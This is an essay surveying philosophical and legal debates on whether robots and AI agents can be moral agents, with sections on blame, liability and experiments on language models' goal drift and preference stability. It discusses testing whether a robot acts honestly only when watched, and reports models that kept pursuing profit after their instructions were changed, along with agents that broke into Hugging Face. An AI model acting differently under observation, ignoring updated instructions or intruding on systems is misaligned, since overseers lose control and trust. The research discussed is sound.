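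Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also judges the argument unsound. He describes its target as "strongly autonomous" weapons, but this can't mean strongly autonomous in Bertolini's sense. A weapon that pursued its own ends, fully aware of what it was doing, would be acting for reasons of some kind, so the third premise would be false of it. The argument is therefore about machines that decide well without strong autonomy. A strongly autonomous weapon would raise a different worry, that it might have bad reasons of its own.

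### Whether a truly autonomous machine must be ethical

Some philosophers think this last worry is confused. Bertolini thought that a robot which could only act morally would be a mere tool. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, hold almost the opposite view, that no machine could be truly autonomous *without* being ethical. Their argument, which descends from Kant, has five steps:

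1. A piece of behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it, in addition to whatever physical causes it has.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Reasons are general. If they justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply.
4. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent, given that they are general.
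5. Unethical behaviour therefore fails to be autonomous action.

The first step separates actions from things that merely happen in or to a body. A hiccup has causes, but nobody hiccups for a reason. If someone holds her breath because she has heard that it stops hiccups, that counts as an action, even if her reason is a bad one. Hooker and Kim, like List, think this is true even if her brain determined that she would hold her breath. They acknowledge that they haven't fully argued for this double standpoint, on which the same behavior can have both causes and reasons, and they invite readers to judge it by what follows from it.

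Reasons create obligations because they are general. Suppose a robot lies to a customer simply because deceiving her is convenient. If convenience justifies the lie, it justifies a lie by anyone who would find one convenient, so the robot is in effect adopting a policy for everyone. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer deceive anyone. The robot's reason therefore violates what Hooker and Kim call the generalization principle, which requires a reason to be consistent with the assumption that everyone who has it acts on it.

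The principle allows some lies. The office workers who hid Anne Frank's family told the police that they didn't know where the family was. They lied to keep the hiding place secret, and this would have worked even if everyone with the same reason had lied and the police had stopped believing them.

Hooker and Kim derive respect for other agents in a similar way. If my reasons justify overriding your plans, they would also justify someone else overriding mine, so I would be deciding that my own decisions should not take effect. A robot may still use force in some cases. If a woman steps into the road without noticing a car, her robot may pull her back, because she had planned to cross only if no car was coming.

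A machine could pass the test only because its reasons were stated too narrowly. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren for non-urgent patients to save time. If every ambulance did so, other drivers would learn to ignore sirens, and sirens would no longer save time. But a programmer might write a separate instruction for each pair of addresses and each hour of the day. Each instruction would apply so rarely that drivers would never notice, so it would pass the test. Hooker and Kim reply that the ambulance's true reason is the general one behind all the instructions, to move patients faster, and that this reason must pass. For a neural network, they say, the designer would have to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed the network's output, because the output alone causes the machine's action without being a reason for it.

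The argument's weakest step is the move from everyday coherence to the coherence required by the generalization principle. Hooker and Kim's argument requires that a reason that fails the principle's test can't explain anything. Yet "he lied because he wanted to get out of the meeting" does explain a lie. The liar can admit that his reason would justify other people's lies just as well, and hope that they don't act on it. His attitude may be selfish or unfair, but it is intelligible, unlike giving a reason for a hiccup.

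Harmless plans can fail the test too. A shopper goes to the market at three because it is quiet then. If everyone who wanted a quiet market went at three, it would be packed, so her plan fails for much the same reason as the liar's. Yet she has obviously performed an action and done nothing wrong. Hooker and Kim might reply that her real plan is to go when few others are going, but if that restatement lets her pass the test, the liar could pass too by saying that he plans to lie when few others are lying.

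The conclusion also has a drawback, since it implies that nobody ever acts unethically. On this view, even a man who spends ten years planning a fraud has not acted as far as the fraud is concerned. In an earlier version of the paper, Hooker (2018) accepts that agents may not be responsible for their actions under this theory, if responsibility implies that they could have chosen otherwise. He thinks ethics does better without this notion of responsibility. Anyone who wants to know whether a robot could be to blame for something will find that hard to accept.

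Even if the argument succeeded, it would offer less protection than the title suggests. A robot that deceived its owner would be just as dangerous if philosophers classed the deception as mere behaviour. Hooker and Kim recommend that we make sure our machines are truly autonomous and not merely independent of our control. But their definition of autonomy requires the machines' reasons to be ethical, so following this recommendation would include solving the original problem of how to make sure they are.

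### Testing for general reasons

Moor suggested judging a robot's ethical competence by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it to justify its own. He preferred justifications because people so often disagree about the decisions. A machine that could defend its decisions persuasively would have been remarkable when he wrote. A language model can now produce a fluent defence of either side of most dilemmas, so a persuasive justification is much weaker evidence of how the machine reached its decision.

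Hooker gives the example of a household robot that has left the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic told it to keep away from water. Hooker thinks that someone who could routinely talk to the robot in this way could rationally regard it as an agent. But the owner can also test the robot's explanation by having the joints rustproofed and seeing whether it starts washing up. If it doesn't, and offers another excuse, the rust probably wasn't its reason.

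Testers can check moral reasons in a similar way. Suppose the grocery robot uses a language model to decide what to do, and it finds a customer's wallet on the pavement. Testers could ask the model "Should the robot return the wallet?" and, separately, "Should the robot keep the wallet?" If the model decides by a general reason, such as that the wallet belongs to someone else, it should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If it answers no to both, its answers conflict, and a tendency to answer no may explain them better than any moral principle.

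As in the trials on the canal path, the testers should vary both the morally relevant details and the irrelevant ones. They could add that the customer had thrown the empty wallet away, or only change her name. They should also invent new cases, because the model's training data probably includes the famous dilemmas and many people's answers to them.

With a robot, the testers can also compare its answers with what it does. They could leave a wallet on its route and watch. To find out whether the robot is like Kant's shopkeeper, they could vary whether it benefits from honesty, for instance by rewarding it for returned wallets in some trials and penalising the delay in others, or by letting it believe that the company's camera is off. A robot that hands back the wallet only when someone is watching has learned what people approve of. If it hands the wallet back when no one is watching, even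 though this delays its deliveries, and does the same with a lost phone or a forgotten coat, the customer's ownership explains its behaviour better than anyone's approval does.

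## Consciousness, blame and liability

Suppose the grocery robot passes all of these tests and returns wallets, phones and coats whether or not anyone is watching. A customer thanks it, then wonders whether this makes any more sense than thanking a lift. Many philosophers think the answer depends on whether the robot is conscious, that is, whether it has inner experiences such as pain.

### Himma's argument for consciousness

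Kenneth Himma defends a version of this view in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009). His argument has five steps:

1. To be a moral agent is to be accountable for one's behaviour under moral standards.
2. Only a being that can freely choose its acts, and that knows right from wrong, is accountable.
3. Each of these capacities presupposes consciousness.
4. Praise, reward, censure and punishment are also rational responses only to beings that can consciously experience states such as pride and shame.
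5. A machine can therefore be a moral agent only if it can be conscious.

According to Himma, to choose freely is to be the direct cause of what one does. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man doesn't freely choose what he does in his rage. Knowing right from wrong requires several abilities. An agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and must grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. She must also notice the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that the gun she is pointing at someone is loaded. And she must recognise that a principle applies in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

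Himma acknowledges that these conditions don't explicitly mention consciousness, so his third step needs separate support. The example of the drugged man doesn't provide it, because he feels his anger intensely but lacks control. A defender of the third step could say that a machine without experiences only manipulates the word "wrong" and doesn't understand it. Semler (2025) disagrees. According to *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, MINT Lab's summary of her article, the core capacities of a moral agent are action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and an entity could have all of them without being conscious.

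Moral understanding is the hardest of these to imagine in a machine that feels nothing. Someone who had never felt pain or fear might learn that torture is wrong and still miss much of the reason why. But a few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we still hold them to the rule against causing it. Their case suggests that an agent can understand a wrong without having experienced the particular harm, though it doesn't show that a machine that feels nothing could do so, because these people do feel other kinds of distress.

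The fourth step would hold even if the third were false. There seems no point in telling a lift that it should be ashamed, whatever it has done. Yet we blame some people who appear to feel no shame, such as a swindler who laughs at his victims. We also blame airlines and banks, which presumably have no experiences beyond those of their staff. Himma could reply that the swindler is at least conscious, and that people angry with an airline are really angry with its managers. This reply is plausible, but if blaming the swindler makes sense although he feels no shame, then blame must have some purpose besides producing shame, and it might serve the same purpose with a machine.

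Himma's conclusion does not rule out machines. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, report that he thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and similar enough to a human being.

### Moral agents without minds

We hold each other to account even though nobody can directly observe another person's experiences. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) propose a "mind-less morality" that leaves experiences out. They count something as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at a given "level of abstraction", which is a choice of which features of a system to include in a description.

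A machine is interactive if it responds to inputs from its surroundings by changing state. It is autonomous if it can also change state without an input. This is a much weaker condition than any philosopher's autonomy, and Behdadi and Munthe rename it "independence" to avoid confusion. The machine is adaptable if it can change the rule that determines its next state from its current state and input.

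Whether a machine changes its rule depends on what the observer includes in its state. Suppose a customer knows only the grocery robot's position, its destination and the day of the week. On a Saturday in June she sees it cross the market square, and on a Saturday in July, with the same destination, she sees it go round. At her level the rule has changed, so the robot is adaptable. An engineer can also see w, the list of scores the robot has learned for each street. At the engineer's level the robot's state is the pair (s, w), and a single fixed rule determines how both parts change. The customer's new rule is only a new state at this level, so the robot isn't adaptable here, although the customer's description is also correct at her level.

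Whether a person counts as a moral agent also depends on the level of description. This is a reply to the obvious objection that someone could turn a machine into a moral agent, or stop it from being one, by deciding what to look at. If the brain is deterministic, a neuroscientist with a complete enough description of a courier would find one unchanging rule governing everything the courier does, however much she seemed to learn. Anyone who says that the robot can't really adapt because its learning algorithm is fixed would have to say the same of the courier. Behdadi and Munthe explain that Floridi and Sanders think the usual criteria for moral agency come from a very low level of description, close to the details of adult human beings. Floridi and Sanders think that at a higher level we can keep what is structurally important and drop the rest.

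Under this account, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold on the observables, and evil if any action violates it. "Evil" here means something close to "out of tolerance" in a factory. An engineer might decide that the robot's speed in metres per second must never exceed its distance in metres from the nearest pedestrian, so that it could travel at up to two metres per second when two metres away. A robot that slightly exceeded this limit just once in ten thousand deliveries would be evil by this definition, and so would one that chased pedestrians.

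Floridi and Sanders say that a moral agent, in their sense, need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Animals and organisations can therefore be moral agents. Their definition lets people assess what a trading program or a robot does without first settling whether it has a mind. But Himma takes "moral agent" to mean an agent that is accountable, so the disagreement is partly about what the term means.

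The separation also has a drawback. If a courier does something evil, she owes somebody an explanation, an apology or compensation. When the robot breaks its speed threshold, it follows only that someone ought to repair it or switch it off, not that the robot owes anybody anything. Calling the robot a moral agent may even make it easier for that person to avoid the question of who is responsible. Grodzinsky and colleagues, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), used the same levels to ask whether a designer could cease to be responsible for a program that rewrites itself. They imagined a program so altered that its designer's original intentions were no longer visible at any level, and argued that the designer would still be responsible because the limits she built into the program had shaped how it changed.

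Behdadi and Munthe describe another way round the problem of other minds, which they attribute to Johansson. On this view, moral agency may well require beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness, but we should treat whoever shows the usual outward signs of these *as if* they had them. This works for people, whose outward signs probably have similar causes to our own. It works less well for a machine trained on human writing, which could reproduce the signs of remorse because remorseful people wrote much of what it learned from.

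### Sullins and Bringsjord

John Sullins asks more of a robot than Floridi and Sanders do and less than Himma does. In "When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?" (2006), he sets three conditions:

1. **Autonomy:** the robot is significantly independent of its programmers, operators and users.
2. **Intentionality:** we can explain its behaviour only by crediting it with some intention or disposition to do good or harm.
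3. **Responsibility:** its behaviour shows an understanding of responsibility towards some other moral agent.

Sullins thinks a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. He imagines a robot that looks after elderly patients. If we can make sense of what it does only by supposing it believes it has a duty to care for them, he would call it a moral agent.

Selmer Bringsjord, one of the inventors of the Lovelace test, denies that a programmed robot could be a moral agent. His example is PERI, a robot in his laboratory that can hold a globe, which represents doing good, or drop it, which represents doing harm. He argues that PERI doesn't choose between them if its program determines what it does. PERI still wouldn't be choosing, on his account, if a random element let it surprise its programmers, because chance would determine the outcome. Ethical Psychology lists Bringsjord among those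 who hold that artificial entities can never have free will. Simon (2020) disagrees with Sullins on similar grounds in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, arguing that robots can make morally charged decisions only on the basis of what people programmed them to do.

Sullins answers that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry program people too, so Bringsjord's argument would show that we aren't moral agents either. He concludes that moral agency can't require such a strong kind of free will, since we may not have it ourselves. Bringsjord can resist this because he doesn't think people are machines. But then his argument rests on a claim about human beings that many of his opponents reject, and PERI adds little to it. Those who already believe that people have a power of choice that is neither determined nor random will agree that PERI lacks it, while others will think that people face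 the same dilemma as PERI.

The weak point in Sullins's account is his third condition, that a robot's behaviour must show an understanding of responsibility. Such behaviour would have been striking evidence of understanding in 2006, but language models can now talk fluently about duties, so a robot's words alone would be much weaker evidence.

### Tollon's proposal to drop moral autonomy

Arguments like this one have persuaded some philosophers that the word "autonomy" does more harm than good. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* criticises Deborah Johnson and her co-authors. They distinguish the engineering sense of autonomy from a moral sense, the capacity to choose freely how to act, which they reserve for human beings. A traffic light and a police officer directing traffic do the same job, but Johnson says they differ morally because designers and users set the light's purposes.

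Tollon objects that Johnson's moral sense of autonomy assumes a libertarian view of free will in humans. We would have to settle the problem of free will before we could tell whether a robot was autonomous in this sense, and Tollon thinks we are unlikely to do so. He proposes leaving this sense out of the debate about artificial agents and keeping questions about autonomy separate from questions about responsibility.

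Tollon gives the example of a drone that flies to a location a human operator has entered and carries out a strike there without further instructions. The location turns out to contain civilians. The drone was autonomous from take-off, but the operator made the mistake, and nobody would hold the drone responsible. He also has doubts about the engineering sense of autonomy. Developers repeatedly take a system back to fix its errors and run it again, so he thinks it is hard to say at what stage it is independent of them.

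His criticism of Johnson is fair, since compatibilists can distinguish people from traffic lights without her assumption. But dropping a word doesn't remove the problem people used it to discuss. If the drone had picked the location itself, its owners would want to know whether the choice was the drone's own, and the answer would depend on some account of control, alternatives or the origin of its goals. Tollon mentions less metaphysical accounts of autonomy, such as acting in accordance with one's aims or free of manipulation, but leaves others to develop one. The case of Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed, shows how quickly the idea of manipulation leads back to the old disputes.

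Behdadi and Munthe go further. They would set aside the theoretical debate about the conditions for moral agency and ask instead how far we should include machines in practices such as blaming, which normally assume that everyone involved is a moral agent.

### The responsibility gap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that accounts of responsibility have usually described people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines don't fit this picture. It is unfair to hold someone responsible for what she can't control, and when a machine changes its own rules while it is working, neither its programmers nor anyone else controls what it does. If the machine then causes harm and can't properly be blamed itself, the result is a responsibility gap, in which no human seems fairly to blame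 either.

Bertolini discusses Matthias's example of a Mars rover that records how it handled each kind of ground and uses those records when it reaches similar ground later. Matthias argues that if the rover misjudged a slope and crashed, it would be wrong to hold the programmer liable, because the decision came from experience the rover acquired for itself. He was less concerned about older programs that store information as explicit symbols, because people can inspect and correct the symbols at any time, which they can't do with the information in a neural network.

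Bertolini thinks that most of this loss of control is only apparent. The rover was doing what its makers built it to do, and they would have given it all the available terrain data and tested it extensively before launch. Makers can finish training a neural network before they sell the machine, just as trainers finish training a guide dog before giving it to a blind person. Evolved controllers also stop changing before they are sold.

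This reply was stronger in 2013 than it is for a robot that keeps learning while customers use it on the streets. But even then, unpredictability is a poor excuse for someone who knew in advance that she couldn't predict what the machine would do. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the example of dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its user can't predict or control it, but she is plainly responsible if she switches it on and it hurts someone. In his view, a machine threatens human responsibility only if it is unpredictable because it is an agent in its own right.

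Robots will still sometimes hurt people even when everyone has taken reasonable care. Falling branches and faulty heart valves do too, and we call those cases accidents. If the responsibility gap is more than a new kind of accident, it must be because the robot, unlike a branch, seems to have *done* the harm.

### Punishing a machine

In an example from "Killer Robots" (2007), which The Gradient quotes at length, Robert Sparrow makes the robot as much like an agent as possible. An aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signaled their wish to surrender. It has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an artificial intelligence does it.

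Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects all of them. The programmers may have warned everybody that the machine could attack the wrong people, and it was built to make choices that they couldn't predict. The commanding officer gave an order, but the order didn't determine which targets the machine chose. The third candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow thinks that whoever is responsible must be a fit object of punishment. People could destroy the machine or frustrate its goals, but that would be punishment only if it suffered in such a way that we would feel we had done something terrible if it turned out to be innocent. If engineers could build a machine like that, there would be little point in sending it to war in place of soldiers, because we ought not to risk its life either. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unjust, because the least we owe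 our enemies is that "someone should accept responsibility for their deaths".

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom The Gradient also discusses, reply that societies already live with machines that sometimes kill without anyone being to blame. If engineers correctly design a bridge to withstand the worst rain in five hundred years, and it collapses in the worst rain in a thousand, no one deserves punishment. They would allow autonomous weapons that put civilians at less risk than human armies do, provided the risk is as low as technology can make it. This would be a good answer if the aircraft had failed to see the white flags, but in Sparrow's case it saw them. An army would still have to ask whether a soldier who shot prisoners deserved punishment, even if better training had made such crimes very rare.

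The Gradient article argues that people could build robots worth blaming. A robot that has to tell civilians from soldiers will sometimes get it wrong, so it needs some way of correcting itself when people criticise it. The article calls the necessary state "machine guilt", which need not feel like anything. A robot in this state represents that it has done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and the state causes it to revise how it judges such actions.

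Blame has at least two functions that don't depend on pain. People use it to mark an action as wrong and to ask the wrongdoer to acknowledge this. A robot with machine guilt could acknowledge its wrong and report what it was changing as a result, so the article concludes that it would deserve blame within the field it was trained for. People could also express condemnation by disabling or destroying the robot, as they do by punishing human offenders. Punishment by definition harms the person punished, so the article calls the version without harm "punishment*". Punishment* might still deter other robots, teach them, and restore public trust. The article suggests that critics who object that the robot doesn't suffer should ask themselves why they want suffering.

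Experiments suggest that people might accept this. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, participants played a game in which they had to find objects, and a robot called Robovie wrongly told them they had lost. Afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. Experimenters were secretly operating Robovie, though 71 per cent of the participants believed it was acting on its own. John Danaher had worried about the opposite result, a "retribution gap" in which people want to see someone punished and a robot doesn't satisfy them. They may then look for a human scapegoat. The Robovie study is evidence that blaming a robot might satisfy people, but it doesn't show that they ought to be satisfied.

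The case for punishment* is weaker than the case for machine guilt. Destroying the aircraft wouldn't teach it anything, and the article concedes that engineers might design robots to revise their judgements as soon as someone told them they had done wrong, which would make punishment* unnecessary. The only remaining reason to punish* them is the message it would send to other people, and it is doubtful that the families of the dead soldiers would accept it. A government that announced it had dismantled the guilty aircraft would have lost only equipment, and might have protected the officers who sent it.

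### Human and robot together

Nyholm thinks such puzzles arise because philosophers imagine robots acting alone. He distinguishes several grades of agency. An agent may simply pursue a goal while responding to its surroundings. It may also follow rules, and act under the supervision of somebody who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism of what it does, and either defend its conduct or change it. Nyholm says a self-driving car has reached every grade except responsible agency. It heads for a destination, obeys traffic laws, and lets a human take control, but it can't discuss whether it drove well.

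A small child is in a similar position, and her case shows why it matters who started the activity. A child who plays with her toys while her father watches is acting on her own. If he tells her to rake the leaves and makes sure she does it properly, they are doing something together, even if she does all the raking. In Nyholm's bank robbery example, a child holds the gun and does most of the work, but an adult planned the robbery and directs it, so the adult is responsible. The car and the military robot are like the child with the rake or the gun, since people set their goals and can stop them.

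The difficulty is then deciding which people are responsible. After one of Google's test cars hit a bus in February 2016, the company accepted some of the responsibility. After a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that May, killing the man in the car, Tesla said that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm suggests asking who can start or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch what it does, and who understands roughly how it works. For the grocery robot, most of the answers point to the company, which decided how the robot should cross a road, although the customer chose the address.

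Nyholm's view is convincing as long as the supervision is real. Someone whose car has driven perfectly for months will probably stop watching the road, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whose work Nyholm reviews, think it would be unfair to expect her to intervene in time. They would make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Nyholm accepts that there would be a responsibility gap if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere, or if people completely lost control of a machine. So he has shown that such gaps are possible only when a machine no longer serves anyone's goals under anyone's supervision, and that people have a duty not to build or release such a machine.

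### The trained dog

People had to decide who should answer for creatures that act without constant direction long before there were robots. A guide dog can lead its owner round roadworks, much as the grocery robot finds a detour, while carrying out a task that people have set. If it trips a passer-by, the dog is not held responsible, but the law can make a person pay. To that extent, weak autonomy creates no gap in liability.

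Sullins considered a comparison between a trained service dog and an intelligent machine. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the comparison fails because the dog, unlike the machine, can have its own place in a network of agents who share moral responsibility.

Bertolini also rejects the comparison, but for legal reasons. The law commonly makes keepers pay for the damage their animals do, because even a well-trained animal is unpredictable and because the keeper benefits from having it. A trained dog that sees a cat may follow its instinct and trip the person holding its lead. A robot that can't modify itself has no such instinct. It can misinterpret its data, or interpret them correctly and make a choice that its program allows but that turns out badly. In both cases Bertolini would hold the maker responsible first, because the maker could have designed the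 robot differently or, if no safe design was possible, should have given it less freedom.

The comparison with a dog fits better when a robot keeps learning. The grocery robot that started following pushchairs had learned a habit nobody taught it, and a robot in a private home might learn bad habits from its owner. But a robot's maker, unlike a dog's breeder, can often send it a correction overnight.

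### Why Bertolini treats robots as products

Bertolini thinks a strongly autonomous robot would be a legal subject with rights and duties, and could own property and use it to compensate its victims. It would also value its freedom and its existence, so the threat of punishment would matter to it. He thinks existing rules would then suffice, since they already cover persons.

Weakly autonomous robots meet none of these conditions, and Bertolini concludes that they are products. Under product liability, a producer pays for harm caused by a defect in what it makes, and the victim doesn't have to show that the producer was careless. Bertolini finds that neither autonomy nor learning takes robots outside these rules. A driverless car processes a vast number of signals, but it is still doing what its makers designed it to do. The owner may also be liable, but for ordinary reasons. If the instructions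 for a robot vacuum cleaner say to keep the door shut and the owner leaves it open, he may have to pay for anything the robot breaks next door.

He also doubts that making a robot legally liable would help anyone. A robot with no income can't pay damages, so its maker, owner or user would have to supply the money. Making the robot liable would mainly limit what those people could lose.

The European Parliament nevertheless raised the idea in a resolution of February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The status would have been a way to organise payment, and robots would not have had to be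 conscious or free to hold it. Companies are also legal persons. More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018, partly because they thought it overestimated what robots could do. The Commission never turned it into legislation, and by October 2020 the Parliament itself was saying that AI systems have no legal personality.

The European Union has instead extended its product liability law. Its 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether it also covered software. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. EU product liability law therefore now treats robots and software agents largely alike.

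The directive also addresses machines that change after their sale. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to continue learning. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is close to a direct answer to Matthias on compensation, though it doesn't establish that anyone was to blame.

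Victims may struggle to prove that a neural network was defective, so courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes this defence.

The directive entered into force in December 2024 and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies only to products that go on the market or into service after that date. If a company puts one grocery robot into service in November 2026 and an identical one in January 2027, and each learns to follow pushchairs and then runs over someone's foot, the 1985 rules will govern the injury caused by the first robot and the new rules the injury caused by the second.

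## Whether present or foreseeable machines meet the criteria

A court can make a company pay for an injury without deciding whether its robot acted freely. Answering that question requires looking at particular machines, because a robot vacuum cleaner has little in common with a software agent that works all night on a programming task. Those two, a driverless car, and a household robot that follows spoken instructions cover much of the range of what engineers can now build.

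### Four machines

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describes agents by a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees, instead of a single grade. An agent can represent its surroundings, itself and its options, and it can have goals. It can assign expected values to its options, select one, and plan and monitor a series of actions. It can also learn when results differ from its expectations, and do all of this more or less independently.

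A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering around it, checks how much dust is on the floor, and switches itself on or off. Chai and Railton compare it with the larva of a sponge, which swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. They see little reason to deny that both are agents of a limited kind. The vacuum cleaner's movements are organised around a task, unlike those of a speck of dust that follows the same path in a draught.

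A driverless car does much more. It combines its sensor readings into a picture of the road and predicts where other road users will go. It keeps choosing a path, often too quickly for anyone to check, but its passenger sets the destination.

The household robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers typically start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Given an instruction to clear the table and the latest images, the network produces a short burst of motor commands. The robot carries them out, takes new images and repeats the process. Some models first generate the next step as text, such as "pick up the plate". The American company Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that robots running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms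 in homes that were not in the training data, though they didn't always succeed. In 2026 Chai and Railton still placed robots and autonomous vehicles largely in research and early deployment. They point out that keeping a family's kitchen stocked, which means looking behind things in the fridge and finding the dates on packets, takes more complex planning than answering a prompt.

In a software agent, an ordinary program sends a language model the user's request, a record of what has happened so far, and a list of tools such as a web browser. The model replies with text that may include a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the record, and sends everything back to the model. This cycle can continue for hours. The model itself usually doesn't change during the job, so whatever keeps the agent working toward its goal has to be in the record or in what the model learned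 beforehand.

METR measures such agents by the length of the tasks they complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time skilled people take. Its estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Some such agents beat Minecraft from one paragraph of instructions, and others broke into Hugging Face.

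The computer scientist Joanna Bryson says in *The Limits of Artificial Agency* that robots that proactively determine their own behaviour are probably a "total anthropomorphic myth". She describes a chatbot that someone regards as a friend as a model derived from human culture, guardrails that a company designed, and a little memory about that user. She also reports a pilot study of humanoid robots in which making a robot more transparent helped people understand it and led them to see it as less autonomous. If that result holds up, people's impressions are poor evidence of autonomy, and it is better to rely on experiments that change something and measure what the machine does.

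### Whether language models keep to a goal

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put language models in charge of a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt, a model's standing instructions, told it either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. No investment served both goals, and news, market data and messages from stakeholders pressed the model towards the goal it didn't have. The researchers measured its drift from the assigned goal as

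D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T,

where S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and T is the total budget. If a fund with a budget of 100 has 75 in the right stocks and 25 in the wrong ones, D is 0.25. A model that keeps perfectly to its goal scores 0, and one that has completely abandoned it scores 1.

Each experiment used ten runs with different stocks and messages. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted, while the newer models showed almost no drift. The newer models did better than the agents in *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, where every agent tended to drift further under such pressure.

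The newer models were less steady when they took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini. They received the record of its 30 steps, including its drift, and continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal, and GPT-5-mini also struggled when the system prompt was vaguer about using the whole budget.

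In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This could be read as a sign that the two had made profit their own goal. Menon and colleagues allow that the models may have chosen to disregard the new instruction, though they may also have failed to register it. Qwen3-235B had also continued GPT-4o-mini's drift, so it may simply follow whatever pattern it finds in the record, including one that another model began.

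Keeping to an assigned goal isn't evidence of strong autonomy either. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which a model had to rank insured patients above uninsured ones, while critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. Under their measure, a model drifts if it puts the sickest patients first, but a decent doctor would do the same. A being with its own goals might depart from its instructions for a good reason. To find out whether a model ever does, researchers would need to check whether it departs from its instructions when patients are dying but follows them when the only influence against them is a bad example in the record.

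The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that some models can pursue a goal for a long time, but little evidence that the goal is ever the model's own. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may pursue goals more consistently.

### Whether stated preferences survive rewording

Language models sometimes change their choice when the same options are listed in a different order, which someone who prefers tea to coffee wouldn't usually do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between short-term and long-term options over ten time horizons. It swapped the order of the options, relabelled them from a and b to x and y, and put the same choice into eight different scenarios. Some models' preferences shifted by more than 20 percentage points from one scenario to another, while others barely changed.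 *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reviews earlier work that found similar effects, including models that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Other evidence points to more stability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) examines preferences that nine open-weight models generated about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's preferences settled quickly under repeated sampling and changed little when the researchers varied the wording, the order of the options or the sampling temperature. Preferences differed considerably between models, and the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. So a model can have its own stable preferences, at least in everyday consumer choices.

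A stable favourite doesn't guarantee that a model's preferences are consistent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested consistency by varying how good an outcome was, rather than how the question described it. A model that would choose a cleaner river over a new library, for example, should also choose an even cleaner river over that library. The researchers wrote "ladders" of seven outcomes, each slightly better than the one below, and kept 100 that passed an audit. They compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, for a total of 420,000 choices per model. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative produces a curve showing how often the model chose each rung, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if it never falls as the outcomes improve.

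| Model | Curves that pass without reasoning | Curves that pass with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

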